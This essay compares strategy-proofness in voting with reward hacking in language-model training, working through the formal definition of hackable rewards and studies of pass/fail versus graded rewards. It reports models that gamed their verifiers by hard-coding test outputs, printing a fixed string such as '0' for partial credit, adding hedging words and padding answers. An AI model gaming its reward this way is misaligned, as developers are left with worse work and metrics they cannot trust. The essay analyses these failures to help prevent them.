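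### Drawing the pair at random

The town can keep the two-option guarantee with many options by drawing two of them at random and deciding between those two by majority vote. It can draw the pair before anyone votes or, as Gibbard suggests, collect full rankings first, so long as the ballots don't influence the draw. A false ranking then changes the result only if the town draws a pair that the voter has ranked in the wrong order. In that case, it can only replace the voter's preferred option with the other one.

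In the town with three groups, each pair comes up with probability 1/3, so honest voting gives the park, the library and the pool a 1/3 chance each. If group 1 falsely ranks the library above the park, the library also wins when those two are paired. The library's chance rises to 2/3, the park's falls to zero and the pool's stays at 1/3. The same lie helped group 1 in the sequence of votes, but here it hurts group 1 by shifting the chance of its favourite, the park, to the library.

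Gibbard calls a rule "duple" if only two options, fixed in advance, can ever win. Random-pair voting is a lottery over duple rules, with one rule for each pair. Gibbard's theorem for voting with chance shows that when voters rank the options without ties, every strategy-proof rule is a lottery over duple rules and "unilateral" ones, in which only one voter's ballot counts.

But random-pair voting is a poor way to make decisions. Suppose there are *m* options and everybody ranks the same one first. It wins if the town draws it, and *m* − 1 of the *m*(*m* − 1)/2 possible pairs include it, so its chance of winning is

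$$\frac{m-1}{m(m-1)/2}=\frac{2}{m}.$$

The unanimous favourite has a 2/3 chance of being built when there are three options and a 1/5 chance when there are ten. With ten options, then, the town builds something that every resident likes less four times out of five. Choosing one of the ten by lot, without a vote, would give the favourite a 1/10 chance, so holding the vote only doubles it.

No adjustment to the draw can fix this completely, because for any pair there could be a third option that everyone prefers to both. Gibbard shows that with at least three options, a strategy-proof rule that never chooses an option everyone ranks below another must be a lottery over dictatorships. One such rule is to draw a ballot at random and build its first choice. This always builds a unanimous favourite, but when residents disagree, it may build something that only one of them wants.

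Even with an honest draw, people can gain by influencing the list of options. Electowiki's *Random Pair* notes that the method has a "teaming incentive", which means that a faction can benefit from proposing several similar options. Suppose 60% of the town prefers a library to any park, and the other 40% prefers any park to a library. If the list has one library and one park, the library is certain to win. If the park's supporters propose eight more park designs, the list has ten options, and the library wins only when it is one of the two drawn, which happens one time in five. The other four times, the town gets a park that most residents didn't want. No voter could have done better by lying on a ballot, but the park's supporters gained by changing which options were likely to reach the vote.

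## Two outcomes compared with two reward values

In training, the closest equivalent of a strategy-proof voting rule would be a reward that never rises while performance on the intended task falls. Skalse and colleagues defined this idea exactly in 2022. We can use their definition to work out the consequences of having two outcomes separately from those of having two reward values.

### Hackable, equivalent and trivial pairs

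The definition concerns a pair of rewards. $R_1$ measures the intended task, and $R_2$ is the reward that the verifier gives. $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ are their expected values under the policy $\pi$. Skalse and colleagues call the pair hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_2(\pi') > J_2(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_1(\pi') < J_1(\pi).$$

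Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the verifier's reward and lowers the true one. If the set contains no such policies, the pair of rewards is unhackable. A switch that raises one reward and leaves the other unchanged doesn't make the pair hackable.

A pair of rewards is unhackable for uninteresting reasons if the two are equivalent or if either is trivial. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, including ties. A reward is trivial if every policy has the same expected value under it. For example, a verifier that passes everything gives a trivial reward. A policy can't raise that reward at the expense of the intended task, but it can't learn anything from it either. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

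### When only two things can happen

The following derivation uses only these definitions. Suppose an attempt must end in either success or failure, and let $p$ be a policy's chance of success. If a reward pays $R(s)$ for success and $R(f)$ for failure, its expected value is

$$J(p) = p\,R(s) + (1-p)\,R(f) = R(f) + p\,\big(R(s)-R(f)\big).$$

Each policy is now a point on a line from 0 to 1, given by its chance of success $p$. If the reward is higher for success than for failure, the expected reward rises steadily with $p$, so it ranks policies only by their chance of success. Any two such rewards are therefore equivalent, even if one assigns 1 to success and 0 to failure and the other assigns 100 and 99. If the verifier assigns a higher reward to failure, it reverses the whole ranking and the pair is hackable. If it assigns the same reward to both, it is trivial.

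This is much like the result for two-option votes, where the rule also had to be monotone. Here, the only other requirement is that the reward favour the right outcome.

A program that plays a board game without draws can fit this description. It can play in an enormous number of ways, but if the designer cares only about winning, and the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the designer's preferences and the reward sort them all into the same two groups. If the designer also objects to some ways of winning, such as crashing the opponent's software, there are at least three outcomes.

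The guarantee also applies to only one question at a time. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) restates the definition for language models, whose expected reward is an average over many questions as well as over responses. Suppose a model answers two yes/no questions equally often. The verifier gives 1 for each right answer and never makes a mistake, but the designer values a right answer to the second question three times as much. A policy that is right half the time on both has an expected reward of 0.5 and is worth (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3)/2 = 1 to the designer. A policy that is right 90% of the time on the first and 30% on the second has a higher expected reward, 0.6, but is worth only 0.9 to the designer. The two reward functions are therefore hackable even though each question has only two outcomes, because two questions together have four possible results. A series of two-option votes can likewise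 end in more than two ways.

### Two reward values over three kinds of attempt

A pass/fail reward has two values, but more than two outcomes are possible. In the largest-number task, a program might find the largest number, print the first one, crash or do something else. The attempts that the verifier passes may not be the ones that do the intended task.

In the simplest mismatch, the verifier accepts every correct attempt and some wrong ones. Moya and colleagues analyse this case, which has three kinds of attempt. Here are two policies that produce them in different proportions:

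| Kind of attempt | Verifier's reward | True reward | Policy one | Policy two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Wrong but accepted | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Rejected | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Switching from policy one to policy two raises the chance of acceptance from 0.6 to 0.9 but lowers the chance of a correct answer from 0.5 to 0.4. The pair of rewards is therefore hackable, even though each has only two values. The hacked share, which is the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong, rises from one sixth to five ninths.

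A third reward value wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose the verifier gave accepted errors some partial score $h$ between 0 and 1. If a policy turns a share $c$ of its attempts from correct into accepted errors, and a share $r$ from rejected into accepted errors, the verifier's reward changes by $h(c+r)-c$ and correctness falls by $c$. The policy gains reward whenever

$$r > \frac{1-h}{h}\,c.$$

With a full score for errors, as in pass/fail, any positive $r$ is enough. With a score of 0.5, $r$ has to be larger than $c$, which it is in the example, so the reward still rises, from 0.55 to 0.65. With a score of 0.1, $r$ has to be more than nine times $c$. Partial scores can make this trade harder, but only a score of exactly zero makes the two rewards equivalent. (With a score below zero, a policy could gain by giving up a few correct answers to avoid many errors.)

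A verifier that never accepts a wrong answer can also be hackable in the formal sense. Suppose the correct answer is one half, and the verifier accepts "1/2" but rejects "0.5". A policy writes "0.5" 60% of the time, "1/2" 10% of the time and something wrong the other 30%. If it switches to writing "1/2" half the time and something wrong the other half, acceptance rises from 10% to 50% while correctness falls from 70% to 50%. On a single question, if a policy can mix responses in any proportions, a non-trivial pass/fail verifier is unhackable only if it judges every possible response correctly.

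### Why nearly every imperfect reward is hackable

Skalse and colleagues' first theorem generalises this. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means some policy together with every policy close enough to it. If a pair of non-trivial rewards is unhackable on such a set, the two rewards are equivalent. The set of all policies qualifies, so a non-trivial verifier is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the intended task does.

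The proof is easiest when the system can choose a policy at random and then stick to it. Suppose a pair of rewards is unhackable and neither is trivial. Some policy must be best under both rewards, and some policy worst under both, since otherwise the rewards would rank some two policies in opposite orders. Mixing the best and worst policies in different proportions gives every expected reward in between. For any other policy, we can therefore find a mixture that matches it under $R_1$ and a mixture that matches it under $R_2$. If these mixtures differ, the one halfway between them scores higher than the policy under one reward and lower under the other, so the pair is hackable. If the two mixtures are the same for every policy, both rewards rank each policy by its matching mixture, so the rewards are equivalent.

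In the three-kind example, the best policy is always correct and the worst is always rejected. Policy one has a 0.6 chance of being accepted and a 0.5 chance of being correct. A mixture of the best and worst policies matches the first figure if it is correct 60% of the time, and the second if it is correct 50% of the time. The mixture halfway between these two is correct 55% of the time and otherwise rejected. Switching from it to policy one raises the chance of acceptance from 0.55 to 0.6 but lowers the chance of being correct from 0.55 to 0.5.

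Tasks with several steps need a more complicated proof, because choosing at random between two policies once is different from choosing at random between their actions at each step. In a hallway, choosing once between "always go left" and "always go right" means keeping to one direction, while choosing afresh at each step may mean wandering back and forth. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper about systems that plan with an inaccurate model of their surroundings, proves it another way. At any policy, each reward has a direction of change that raises it fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change raises one reward and lowers the other. If they are the same throughout an open set of policies, the two rewards must rank all policies alike.

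Unlike the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, this theorem needs no exception for two outcomes. It still applies there, but the equivalence it requires is very easy to achieve. If the reward is 1 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst, the designer has no values left to choose when there are only two outcomes. With three, the designer has to get the middle value exactly right, and with $n$ outcomes there are $n-2$ such values. A verifier that accepts errors sets one of those values to 1 when it should be 0.

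### The step-function example

A pass mark can cause the same problem even when it never puts two outcomes in the wrong order. In an example by Skalse and colleagues, an agent on a line can move left, move right or stay. The true reward follows a smooth bell curve over the positions, and the verifier's reward is a step function that flattens this curve into levels. The agent is at B, between A and C.

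For example, suppose the true reward is 0.4 at A, 0.5 at B and 1 at C, and the pass mark is 0.5, so the step function gives 0, 1 and 1. Staying at B has a true reward of 0.5 and always passes. Moving to A or C with equal probability has an expected true reward of 0.7 but passes only half the time. Staying at B instead of taking the gamble therefore doubles the verifier's expected reward but lowers the expected true reward.

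The step function only merges positions that have different true rewards. According to Skalse's summary of the work, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, functions in general can safely simplify one another in this way. This can fail for rewards because a policy can mix outcomes, and the average over a mixture depends on how much better one outcome is than another. The step function keeps the order of the three positions, apart from the tie, but it doesn't show that C is much better than B while B is only slightly better than A.

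Hackable pairs also matter for policies within a small margin of the best possible reward and for nearly deterministic policies, because each of these sets contains an open set. In the three-kind example, the policies with at least a 99% chance of acceptance include one that is correct 99% of the time and rejected 1% of the time, and another that always produces accepted errors. Switching from the first to the second raises acceptance by one percentage point and lowers correctness from 99% to zero.

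Keeping the policy close to its starting point doesn't change the theorem's conclusion either, although it limits how much correctness can fall. If policy one's probabilities move only from 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.499, 0.102 and 0.399, acceptance still rises by 0.001 and correctness falls by 0.001.

The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions. It also doesn't apply directly to the policies a particular language model can represent, because there are far more possible texts than model parameters, so the model can't make most small changes to the probabilities. But a pair is hackable if the model can represent two policies like the ones in the table, which only requires the ability to shift probability among three broad kinds of response.

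### Finite sets of policies and a correction

A pair of rewards can be unhackable without being equivalent or trivial if there are few enough policies. Suppose a system can't mix the three kinds of attempt, so it must always be correct, always produce accepted errors or always be rejected. The verifier's reward for these three policies is 1, 1 and 0, and the true reward is 1, 0 and 0. No switch between policies raises one reward and lowers the other, so the pair is unhackable. This is a fairly weak assurance, though, because switching from always being rejected to always producing accepted errors raises the verifier's reward from 0 to 1 while the true reward stays at 0.

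The protection also disappears with more questions. If the system gives a fixed answer to each of ten questions, it has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies to choose from. One policy gives five correct answers, one accepted error and four rejected answers. Another gives four correct answers, five accepted errors and one rejected answer. These are the same proportions as in policies one and two, so the pair is hackable again.

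Skalse and colleagues illustrate finite sets with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values the rooms equally. If the robot gets a point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, its reward and the owner's values form an unhackable pair. If it gets a point only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more points than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Giving one point per room when the owner values them differently can also be safe or unsafe. The pair is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner. It is hackable if the kitchen is worth 3 instead, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more points than cleaning the kitchen but is worth only 2.5 to the owner.

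Even the safe cases are safe only if the robot doesn't act at random. The robot in the earlier example gets one point each for cleaning the attic and the bedroom. If it cleans the attic and the kitchen every day, it earns one point a day for work worth 2. If it cleans the attic and the bedroom six days in ten and does nothing on the rest, it averages 1.2 points a day, but its work is worth only 1.2 a day.

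According to their second theorem, if a finite set of policies contains at least two that behave differently, every reward on that set can be paired with a non-trivial reward so that the two are unhackable but not equivalent. The proof gradually changes the original reward into its negative. This reverses every preference between two policies, and each preference must become a tie before it reverses. Stopping at the first tie gives a reward that has lost at least one preference but reversed none.

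*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found a gap in this argument. The first tie might make all the policies tie at once, leaving a trivial reward. The corrected theorem therefore excludes sets of policies whose visit counts all lie on one line. A policy's visit counts are the expected number of times it takes each action in each situation, with later steps weighted less. For a system that gives a single response, they are the probabilities of the responses.

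The two-outcome case falls under this exclusion. A policy with success probability $p$ has visit counts $(p, 1-p)$, and all such points lie on a line. The gap in the proof is easy to see here because a reward consists of two numbers, $R(s)$ and $R(f)$. A continuous change from a reward that favours success to one that favours failure must pass through $R(s)=R(f)$, where every policy has the same expected reward. With three outcomes, a reward is a point in three-dimensional space. The trivial rewards, which give all three outcomes the same value, form a line in that space, and the change can go round it.

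The 2026 paper proves that when visit counts are collinear, any two non-trivial rewards are either equivalent or hackable, which agrees with the derivation for two outcomes. The result also covers any set of only two policies, because two points always lie on a line. If one reward ranks the first policy higher, any other non-trivial reward must either give the same ranking or reverse it. The original theorem was wrong about the two-policy case, but the paper describes the correction as minor and keeps the broader conclusions.

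Even the corrected theorem has little practical use. According to Skalse's summary, the partner reward it provides can be almost the same as the original reward, with a small adjustment that creates a tie. A developer who could write a reward that close to the true one would have little need for the theorem.

### Where the comparison with voting fails

A two-option vote has two possible results, whereas a pass/fail reward has two possible marks that the verifier can give. Approval voting is a better match for the reward because each voter marks every candidate yes or no, and the candidate with the most yeses wins. With ten candidates there are ten possible winners, and voters have to think strategically. Suppose a voter prefers the park to the library and the library to the pool. If the close contest is between the library and the pool, the voter should approve of the library, but if it is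 between the park and the library, they shouldn't. Gibbard's broader theorem about game forms covers this case, because more than two options can win.

Voters also have preferences before they vote, and they can misreport them on the ballot. In the formal account of training, a policy has no preferences to report. Training adjusts the probabilities of its actions, and an attempt is one of those actions. A program that prints the first number on a list fails the task without misreporting any preference. So the guarantee that honesty is always best doesn't carry over to training, because there is no honest attempt to compare with a dishonest one.

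Strategy-proofness is a property of the voting rule alone, so anyone can verify that majority rule is monotone without knowing what the voters want. Unhackability depends on both the verifier and the intended task, so checking for it also requires knowing what counts as success at that task. If two developers used the same tests for different purposes, the reward might be unhackable for one and hackable for the other.

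Gibbard's theorem applies when a system learns from several people's demonstrations of what they want, just as it does when a system is trained on several people's judgements. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) considers the case of demonstrations and proposes using ones that have consequences for the demonstrators, so that misleading the system has a downside. For example, a gardener who pretends to prefer carrots would have to spend a season growing them. If the system could end up behaving in only two ways, a majority vote among the demonstrators would also give them no reason to mislead it. Both methods discourage people from misreporting what they want, but neither stops the system from exploiting a flawed verifier later.

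Gaming becomes possible at three options in voting and at three outcomes in training, but for different reasons. A voter with three options has more than one pair to rank, and lying about one pair can change the result for another. In training, a third outcome allows a reward to have a middle value. Two rewards that never rank any two outcomes in opposite orders can then still disagree about mixtures of outcomes, because each mixture is scored by its average reward.

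### Why a hackable reward may not be hacked

Skalse and colleagues stress that an unhackable pair rules out reward hacking, but that hacking won't necessarily occur with a hackable pair. A pair is hackable if two suitable policies exist, even if training never produces either of them or never moves from the better one to the worse one.

They regard their definition as arguably too strict, mainly because it treats the two rewards symmetrically. For a robot that learns to wash dishes, some possible policy would solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty. Its low dishwashing reward and enormous true value are enough to make the pair of rewards hackable, even though the robot is very unlikely to find that policy. Simple policies with low reward and high true value are more worrying, because training may find them early. The developer then sees good results and trusts the reward, and further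 training makes things worse.

Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring disagreements below some size, or weighting them by how likely training is to encounter the policies involved. Another way to weaken the requirement is to compare fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which also calls the definition strict, proves that a repaired reward is unhackable relative to just two policies, the one that is best under the repaired reward and a reference policy. This is a much weaker claim than unhackability over all policies, but it covers whether optimising the reward leaves developers with a worse policy than they could have had, which they care about.

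For policies one and two, the same comparison gives a bad result because correctness falls. Whether real training would move from one to the other depends on the starting policy and on how each update shifts probability between correct answers and accepted errors, but it can happen. When Moya and colleagues trained a small language model, its acceptance rose while its correctness fell.

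## What all-or-nothing rewards protect against

A reward with only two values can still be hacked, but it rules out some kinds of gaming. A pass/fail reward gives nothing for a near miss and nothing extra for an answer that looks especially good, so a policy can't raise its reward by collecting partial credit or by replacing plain correct answers with wrong ones that score higher.

### Why the mix of accepted answers can stay the same

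Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy, so that a model keeps its other abilities while it learns. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, state the usual objective. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

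The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

We can find the best policy exactly. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $R(y)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

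$$\beta\log Z \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second subtracts $\beta$ times the divergence from $\pi^*$, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The ideal trained policy is therefore the starting policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ and then rescaled.

With a pass/fail reward, this multiplies every accepted response by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$. Correct answers and accepted errors grow in proportion, and the hacked share stays where it started. Suppose a policy begins with 20% correct answers, 1% accepted errors and 79% rejected answers, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. This table compares the ideal policies for three ways of scoring the accepted errors, when a correct answer scores 1 and a rejected one 0:

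| Score for accepted errors | Correct | Accepted errors | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20% | 1% | 4.8% |
| 1 (pass/fail) | 95.2% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 1.5 | 11.9% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With a pass/fail reward, almost every answer passes after training, and about 95% of the passing answers are correct. If a graded reward scores the errors 0.5 higher than correct answers, the odds of an error relative to a correct answer rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. The policy then gives correct answers less often than it did before training.

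The last row shows that finer scores can also help. A grader that marked the errors down by half a point would nearly eliminate them. Pass/fail is the cautious choice for a developer who doesn't know which way the finer scores are wrong.

It isn't enough for the finer scores to be right on average, either. Suppose half of the accepted errors score 1.5 and the other half 0.5, so their average equals the score of a correct answer. The hacked share still rises to about 79%, because the multiplier grows exponentially with the score and the high-scoring half outweighs the low-scoring half. Training a policy hard on graded scores shifts it toward the answers that the grader overrates most.

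All of this describes an idealised optimum, but actual training takes many small steps based on samples and may stop far from it. The hacked share can grow along the way, as it did for Moya and colleagues' model. Some developers also drop the penalty by setting $\beta$ to zero. Every mixture of accepted answers is then equally good under a pass/fail reward, so the objective no longer favours the original mix.

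### Collecting partial credit

*Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) tested partial credit while training a small model to write programs in Lua, a less common programming language. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test. In two training runs, a program that finished without crashing but printed a wrong answer earned 0.2.

On 105 competition problems held out from training, the model trained on pass/fail rewards solved 24.8% at the first attempt, while the two models trained with partial credit solved 13.3% and 15.6%. On a second benchmark, the pass/fail model scored 23.0% and the partial-credit models scored 18.6% and 20.2%, but that gap may be chance, since two repeats of the pass/fail run scored 19.9% and 21.6%.

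The programs are better evidence of gaming than the scores. During training, reward from the 0.2 credit grew faster than reward from full solutions. The models often announced a "draft" answer and then wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, but the models were then very likely to hard-code the expected outputs. The researchers kept the pass/fail reward.

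This result doesn't follow from the formula for the ideal policy. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a full mark multiplies a program's probability by $e^{10}$, while the partial credit multiplies it by only $e^2$. Even if only one program in a thousand is correct at first and the rest earn 0.2, the ideal policy is correct about three quarters of the time. But this project used no drift penalty, and training doesn't go straight to an optimum. It reinforces outputs the model already produces that score above average, and programs that merely run are much easier to produce than programs that work.

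For a similar reason, DeepCoder, an open coding model released in 2025, was rewarded in training only for solutions that passed every test. Its developers warned that rewarding the share of tests passed could teach the model to print the answers to the public tests or to pass only the simple cases.

### Chasing high scores

Partial credit in these coding projects came in one or two crude steps. Many other rewards vary continuously, so a policy can keep raising its score after it has stopped improving at the task.

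Chen and colleagues compared a continuous reward with a pass/fail one for reducing factual errors. Their pass/fail verifier was a language model that compared a whole response with documents retrieved from the web, and gave 1 if it found no contradiction. The continuous reward, VeriScore, splits a response into separate claims and scores it by how many of them the documents support. These are their results for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters:

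| Training reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | General answer quality (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Pass/fail | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge how good answers to everyday requests are. Both rewards reduced the number of errors, but training on VeriScore made the answers worse in other ways. The model learned to add true but irrelevant statements or to keep to generalities that nobody could dispute, both of which raise the proportion of supported claims. The pass/fail verifier would also accept such padding, but the padding wouldn't increase the reward, because an answer that contains an error still fails and an answer without errors already passes.

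The model trained on pass/fail did become briefer. In short biographies, its average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. So it mostly left out things that it would have got wrong. (Its advantage on short questions has a simpler explanation, which is that "I don't know" contradicts nothing and therefore passes.)

Having only two values may not explain all of this, because the rewards also differed in whether they scored the whole response or separate claims, and in whether they checked for contradiction or support. When Chen and colleagues turned VeriScore into a pass/fail reward with a cutoff at 0.5, the quality of the answers still suffered. A fairer test of coarse scoring kept the same language model as verifier but asked it for a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a pass/fail verdict. The trained model then exploited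 the verifier's bias toward certain styles. Together, the two tests suggest that coarse scoring helped, but that a cutoff doesn't fix a badly chosen score.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, compared the two kinds of reward more directly while training a chatbot for emotional support. A learned reward model estimated the probability that the chatbot's reply was better than a reference reply. The reward was either that probability or just a yes/no verdict on whether the chatbot's reply was better. Reward hacking, which with this reward model mainly meant increasingly long replies, began later with the yes/no reward. This is fairly weak evidence, since it comes from a chart of training runs without stated numbers, and the yes/no reward delayed the hacking rather than preventing it.

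### Scores that differ between equally good answers

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that finer scores are easier to exploit because of what they call oversensitivity, which means giving different scores to equally good answers. They asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. One popular reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, though both answers are correct. A policy trained on these scores would learn to favor one correct answer over the other.

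They prove a theorem for a simplified case. Suppose that answers are either good or bad, and that a reward model's score is the true quality plus uniform random-looking noise. The noise is always smaller than half the gap between good and bad, so every good answer outscores every bad one. To compare rewards, pick a tolerance $\epsilon$, as a fraction of the gap, below which two scores count as equal. The chance that a good answer beats a bad one by more than $\epsilon$ is $1-\epsilon^2/2$. The chance that two equally good answers count as equal is $\epsilon(2-\epsilon)$. The average of these two chances is

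$$\tfrac12 + \epsilon - \tfrac34\epsilon^2,$$

which is never more than 5/6, a value it reaches when $\epsilon$ is 2/3. A pass mark placed midway between good and bad gets both comparisons right every time, so its average is 1.

This argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the noise never makes a bad answer look good, so no bad answers are accepted. The second is that somebody has set the pass mark correctly. The Wimbledon example breaks the first assumption. The reward model gave a score of −18.8 to Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, so any pass mark low enough to accept Farah would also accept Sock.

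A pass mark in the wrong place can make rewards less accurate. When Viswanathan and colleagues split each set of answers at the median score, four reward models that had ranked good answers above bad ones in 93–99% of comparisons did so in only 66–68%. Their own method estimates how uncertain each score is, groups answers whose scores are probably equivalent, and rewards the groups by rank. This usually leaves more than two reward levels, so its success is evidence for coarser rewards in general, but not specifically for pass/fail.

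One test of the method used a reward with a deliberate flaw. The reward model was trained on pairs of answers, 80% of which rewarded following instructions and 20% of which rewarded hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". A policy trained on the raw scores improved at the task at first, then hedged more and more and got worse at it. Asked to solve a riddle, it eventually answered "You could be a Casino possibly". A policy trained on grouped scores hedged much less and kept most of its ability to follow instructions.

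They then trained a model with four existing reward models, two strengths of drift penalty and three benchmarks, which makes 24 comparisons. Grouping the scores was clearly better in ten and made no significant difference in the other 14. In one of those 14, the average mathematics score dropped from 51.6 to 33.4, but the drop was not significant because one of the three runs had collapsed, which made the results too scattered.

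### When every attempt gets the same mark

Coarse rewards also discard information, because a model trained in the usual way learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical marks. If a model passes a question with probability $p$ and makes $n$ independent attempts, the chance of a wasted group under pass/fail is

$$p^n + (1-p)^n.$$

If a model attempts a question eight times, the chance that all the attempts get the same result is less than 1% when it passes half the time, 66% when it passes 95% of the time, and 92% when it passes 1% of the time. With pass/fail rewards, the model therefore learns most from questions of medium difficulty and very little from the hardest ones.

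In *VeRPO*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this waste while training Qwen3-8B to write code, with ten attempts per problem and up to four rounds of revision. Under a pass/fail reward, 60% to 70% of the groups gave no signal. That share stayed below 25% with VeRPO, which adds credit for each test a program passes.

VeRPO weights this credit so that easy tests count for little. A test's weight falls as more of the current attempts pass it. A test that every attempt passes starts with about 14% of the weight of one that none passes. A further adjustment shrinks the weights of similarly easy tests, so that many of them can't outweigh a few hard ones. VeRPO also keeps a separate reward for passing the whole set.

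Compared with pass/fail training, VeRPO raised the average score over six benchmarks by 3.1 percentage points, or by 1.3 points when the model had only one round. It raised the score on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, from 31.6% to 40.4%. Some of the improvement comes from other changes, such as a different way of scaling rewards. With those changes but no credit for individual tests, the Codeforces score was 34.7%, so the credit seems to account for about six of the roughly nine points gained.

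The unweighted share of tests passed was a much less useful reward. Used alone, it raised the Codeforces score to 33.4% but lowered scores on two of the other four benchmarks reported for this comparison. Wang and colleagues also tried a learned reward model that scored the code, but multi-round training with it collapsed after about 190 steps. Both are graded rewards, but only the learned one was unstable in this experiment.

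Fu, Zhang and colleagues (*RefineRL*, 2026) found a larger benefit from partial credit. To calculate the reward, they run a problem's tests in a fixed order, count how many a program passes before its first failure, divide by the total and square the result. Passing the first half of the tests earns 0.25, and passing the first nine tenths earns 0.81. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same data once with each of three rewards, then tested it on two sets of problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Before training, the model solved 62.7% of the first set and 55.2% of the second. Pass/fail training raised these scores to 64.2% and 55.4%, a linear reward to 68.2% and 59.9%, and the squared reward to 70.4% and 61.6%.

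These gains don't contradict the failure in *Agnostics*, because the two kinds of partial credit reward different things. A program can run without crashing while ignoring the problem, but to pass any tests it has to get some outputs right. Test-based credit can still be gamed. If 70% of a problem's tests have the answer "no", a program that always prints "no" earns 0.7 when the reward is the share of tests passed. Under Fu and colleagues' rule, credit stops at the first failed test, so if the first "yes" is the third of ten tests, the same program earns only 0.04.

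Pass/fail training can work even when a model rarely passes, though the developer may have to run many failed attempts before getting a success. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues report that a model with an average pass rate of 0.09% began to learn. They used 32 attempts per problem, so at most about 3% of the first groups of attempts would be expected to contain a success. Rewards for the two least familiar languages, Fortran and OCaml, stayed at zero for the first several steps before they rose.

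### When half-right answers get in the way

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* by Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) gives a more general account of when partial credit helps. In their simplified model of training, the upward push on an answer equals its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. A common answer with a slightly above-average reward can therefore gain more than an excellent but rare one.

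For example, suppose a model gives a fully correct answer 1% of the time, a half-right answer 30% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. If half-right answers earn 0.5, the average reward is 0.16. The push on the correct answer is 0.01 × (1 − 0.16) = 0.0084, and the push on the half-right answer is 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.16) = 0.102, about twelve times as much. With a pass/fail reward, the average is 0.01, so the push on the correct answer is 0.0099 and the push on the half-right answer is slightly negative.

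Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long. If the best answer is rare enough at the start, the policy first comes to give the mediocre one almost every time. It then learns very slowly, because its answers vary too little to learn much from. Giving the mediocre answer the lowest possible reward prevents this and speeds up learning, even though that reward understates how good the answer is.

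The theorem covers a single question and assumes that training on one answer has no direct effect on how the model rates another. If half-right answers resemble correct ones, learning them can help the model learn the correct ones, and the obstacle may disappear. If learning half-right answers makes correct ones less likely, the delay is worse and the policy may never reach the best answer.

They also tested this on a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, with prompts that imposed two requirements on a response, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each requirement met, and the other gave 1 only for meeting both. When the model already met one requirement much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the model met the two about equally often at the start, both rewards tended to work. There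 were exceptions, including cases where one requirement was much easier, yet partial credit taught both quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed. The starting probabilities are therefore useful for choosing a reward, but they don't always predict which one will work better.

### The errors that still pass

None of this protects against accepted errors. Under a pass/fail reward they earn 1, the most any answer can earn. At best, training preserves the starting mix of accepted answers, and on hard questions that mix may be poor. If a model answers a question correctly 0.1% of the time and gives accepted errors another 1% of the time, the hacked share is 91% before training begins. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the ideal policy passes almost always but is right only 9% of the time.

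The overall hacked share can rise even when the share on each question stays fixed. Suppose half of the training questions are hard ones like this one, and half are like the earlier example, with 20% correct answers and 1% accepted errors. Before training, few accepted answers come from the hard questions, and the overall share is 9%. The ideal policy passes nearly every time on both kinds, so the hard questions supply half of the accepted answers and the overall share rises to 48%.

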